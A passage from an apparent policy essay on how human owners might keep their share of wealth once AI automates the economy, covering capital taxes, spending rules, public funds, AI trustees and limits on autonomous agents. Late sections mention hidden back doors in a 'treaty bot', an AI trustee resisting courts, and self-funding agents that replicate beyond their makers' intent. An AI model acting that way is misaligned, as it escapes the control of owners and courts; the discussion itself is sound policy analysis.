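| Limits on autonomous AI agents | Both |

Bostrom feared that outsourcing mental functions to specialist modules would displace eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and hobbies. He considered a ban, but it would lose the efficiency that outsourcing often brings. He preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that people would outsource only where the returns were greatest.

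Markets alone wouldn't do this, he argued, partly because of free-riding and imperfect property rights. The values of eudaemonic agents might also drift, and they would then spend on growth the money they had set aside for a life with hobbies. His tax would create a problem for satiable owners, because the modules he described include ones that manage a person's assets. Owners might receive the subsidy but also pay a tax on their delegate.

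Bostrom thought only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could sustain such a policy. A country that adopted it alone would grow more slowly than its rivals. If it grew at 25% a year and a rival grew at 30%, its size relative to the rival would halve about every 18 years. Countries that foresaw this might drop the policy before anyone overtook them. Besides a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code could be a singleton if it could enforce itself.

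The claim that a country needs a world authority is too strong if its citizens care only about how much they have, not about their share of the world's wealth. A country that falls behind can still subsidise its citizens without one if defence is cheap enough to keep richer neighbours out. It does need a world authority if it wants to keep its share, or if being small makes it an easy target.

### Capital taxes and compulsory spending

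Trammell and Patel propose a steep capital tax whose rate rises with wealth. A flat tax wouldn't stop shares of wealth from diverging, because it slows the growth of large and small fortunes equally. Suppose a rival reinvests everything while a satiable owner spends 2% of a smaller fortune each year. An extra 2% annual tax on the rival would keep their shares constant, so the owner wouldn't need a delegate who saves more.

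Taxing capital would slow growth, and in an economy driven by capital the damage would compound. Trammell and Patel consider a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared out equally. This wouldn't discourage saving and would give everyone an income, but it would still let ownership of capital concentrate. They think taxes on large inheritances would do less harm than other capital taxes, because people care less about money for their heirs than about money for themselves. Mowshowitz objects that in such a world the very rich, whether humans or AIs, might never die. Taxing natural resources wouldn't drive them abroad, but it would raise too little today to limit inequality.

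Capital can also leave a country that raises its tax. An investor with equal amounts in two countries could respond to a tax rise in one by reinvesting all returns in the other. At a 5% return, the second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year. Robot factories wouldn't need a local workforce and could eventually operate at sea or in space, outside any country's territory.

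Large countries can still pressure tax havens. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States if they hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But under full automation the haven that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope, without much confidence, that AI will make treaties easier to monitor and enforce. Mowshowitz thinks major powers could impose such a tax on Earth if they wanted to, but he asks how anyone would collect it from the owner of a galaxy. He also cares less about shares of wealth. He would let other people keep their galaxies if he could have a thousand times his present wealth and live indefinitely in peace, and he thinks a very small tax would be enough to support everyone.

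Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring individuals to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, as American law requires of foundations. If everyone had to spend at least 5% a year and insatiable owners spent exactly that, a satiable owner who did the same would keep pace with them. But the rule would prohibit spending a fixed sum and reinvesting the rest, which is the cheapest way for a satiable owner to keep up. Someone with $1 billion who wants to spend $2 million a year would have to spend another $48 million.

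Determined savers might get around the rule by counting investments, such as research funding, as spending. If the rule did work, Mowshowitz fears it would cause enormous waste. And if it didn't cover companies, governments and AIs, they would outgrow human owners. Trammell and Patel also mention the opposite rule, a maximum spending rate for people who might otherwise use up the assets that they and their heirs will always have to live on.

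### Pooled investments and public funds

Small owners fall behind partly because they can't invest in private firms. Trammell and Patel suggest letting some banks invest their customers' savings more freely, with stronger deposit insurance. Depositors would earn returns closer to those of large investors, but taxpayers would bear more of the losses. Governments could also relax the rules for listed companies, or tax private firms more heavily, so that more go public. The main objection is that weaker disclosure rules would make it harder for small investors to tell good companies from bad ones, and that difficulty is much of the reason they avoid private firms now. Better access would help owners keep their share without slowing anyone else's growth, but it would help them only in proportion to what they already own.

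Public funds can give a stake to people who own nothing. An American law of July 2025 created "Trump accounts", into which the government deposits $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the children generally can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18. At a 5% return, $1,000 would become about $2,400 by then. American households own roughly $500,000 per person, so the deposit is about 0.2% of an equal share of that wealth. The accounts do broaden ownership, but they are far too small to live on or to slow the concentration of wealth.

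Governments can also own assets themselves. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund, and in August the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Citizens can't individually sell any of that stake, and they benefit only if the government spends the proceeds well.

A basic income would provide for people without needing a fund. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* describes it as the best-known proposal for universal benefits, with support from Elon Musk and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton. A fixed payment would cover a satiable person's needs even as their share of the economy fell toward zero, but they would depend on each new government's willingness to pay. Shares in a fund are somewhat safer, because a government would have to seize property to take them back, whereas it could cut a basic income by changing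 its budget.

Trammell and Patel suggest that if nobody minds concentrated control, the state might as well own everything and share the proceeds. AI entrepreneurs could still compete under state ownership, so this needn't mean central planning. But citizens would have no private wealth to fall back on if the state stopped sharing the proceeds.

### AI that binds heirs and managers

Trammell and Patel expect families to use "commitment technology" against spendthrift heirs. This could include AI, because developers may find it much easier to commit an AI to a policy than to commit a person. A founder could appoint an AI trustee that pays each heir a fixed sum and reinvests the rest, even if the heirs ask for more. This would preserve the family's share by preventing the spending that breaks up most fortunes. In principle, an AI could also monitor the fund's other managers.

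The founder would have to be sure of what the AI will do, but today's AI systems are hard to inspect. Assadi discusses a related idea, the "treaty bot", an AI that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. One party might hide a back door in it that a less sophisticated party might not be able to find. Shulman suggests inspecting the code and training data that go into an AI, since inspectors may not detect a back door in the finished system. Governments might manage that for a major treaty, but a family with $50 million would probably have to trust a supplier.

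An AI trustee that can't depart from its instructions also causes problems if the founder was wrong. Heirs might need the capital in an emergency, or want things the founder never imagined. If the founder lets the AI make exceptions, the heirs will try to persuade it that every year warrants one. Courts could still cancel the arrangement, as Pennsylvania's did with Jonathan Holdeen's orders to accumulate. An AI built to resist the heirs might also resist the court, which would give a government good reason to ban such trustees.

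### Limits on autonomous agents

Millidge's proposal to keep AI agents to short tasks would prevent the competition from starting. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* gives the clearest reason for such a limit. An agent that earns more than it spends can survive without an owner. It can then pay for copies of itself, and the copies that earn and spread best will become more common, whatever their makers wanted.

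*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) proposes a narrower limit, covering systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. The reasons it gives are mainly about safety, including the danger that an outsider hijacks an agent and uses it against the person it works for.

If everyone obeyed Millidge's limit, no AI could build up a fortune in competition with human owners, so the limit would protect both the owners' share and their level. Satiable owners, though, would lose the delegate they most want. They could hire a human to direct the AI's short tasks, but that would bring back much of the cost and distraction they had hoped to avoid. Insatiable owners would face the same restriction but would probably mind the daily work less.

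The limit also has to hold everywhere. Patel warns that if democracies make AI too hard to use, the fastest growth may happen in a country with no controls and hardly any redistribution. He is less worried about AIs that abandon human law entirely. Humans initially own the factories and power stations, so AIs that rent them under contract should grow faster than AIs that start over in a desert, but only until those AIs have built their own.

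Carlsmith has warned that limiting competition takes a lot of control. To enforce Millidge's rule, someone would have to know what every large computer is running and be able to shut it down. Bostrom's plan might need even more control, because new kinds of growth-seeking agent could emerge from ordinary learning and from people's efforts to enhance themselves. He thought that preventing them completely might require a static society that banned personal experiments. He called such a "fossilized" world undesirable in itself, which is partly why he favoured taxes and subsidies.

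A satiable owner faces a more immediate danger. An authority able to find and stop every unwanted agent could also find and seize every private fortune, and if it governed the whole world, the owner would have nowhere to move the money.
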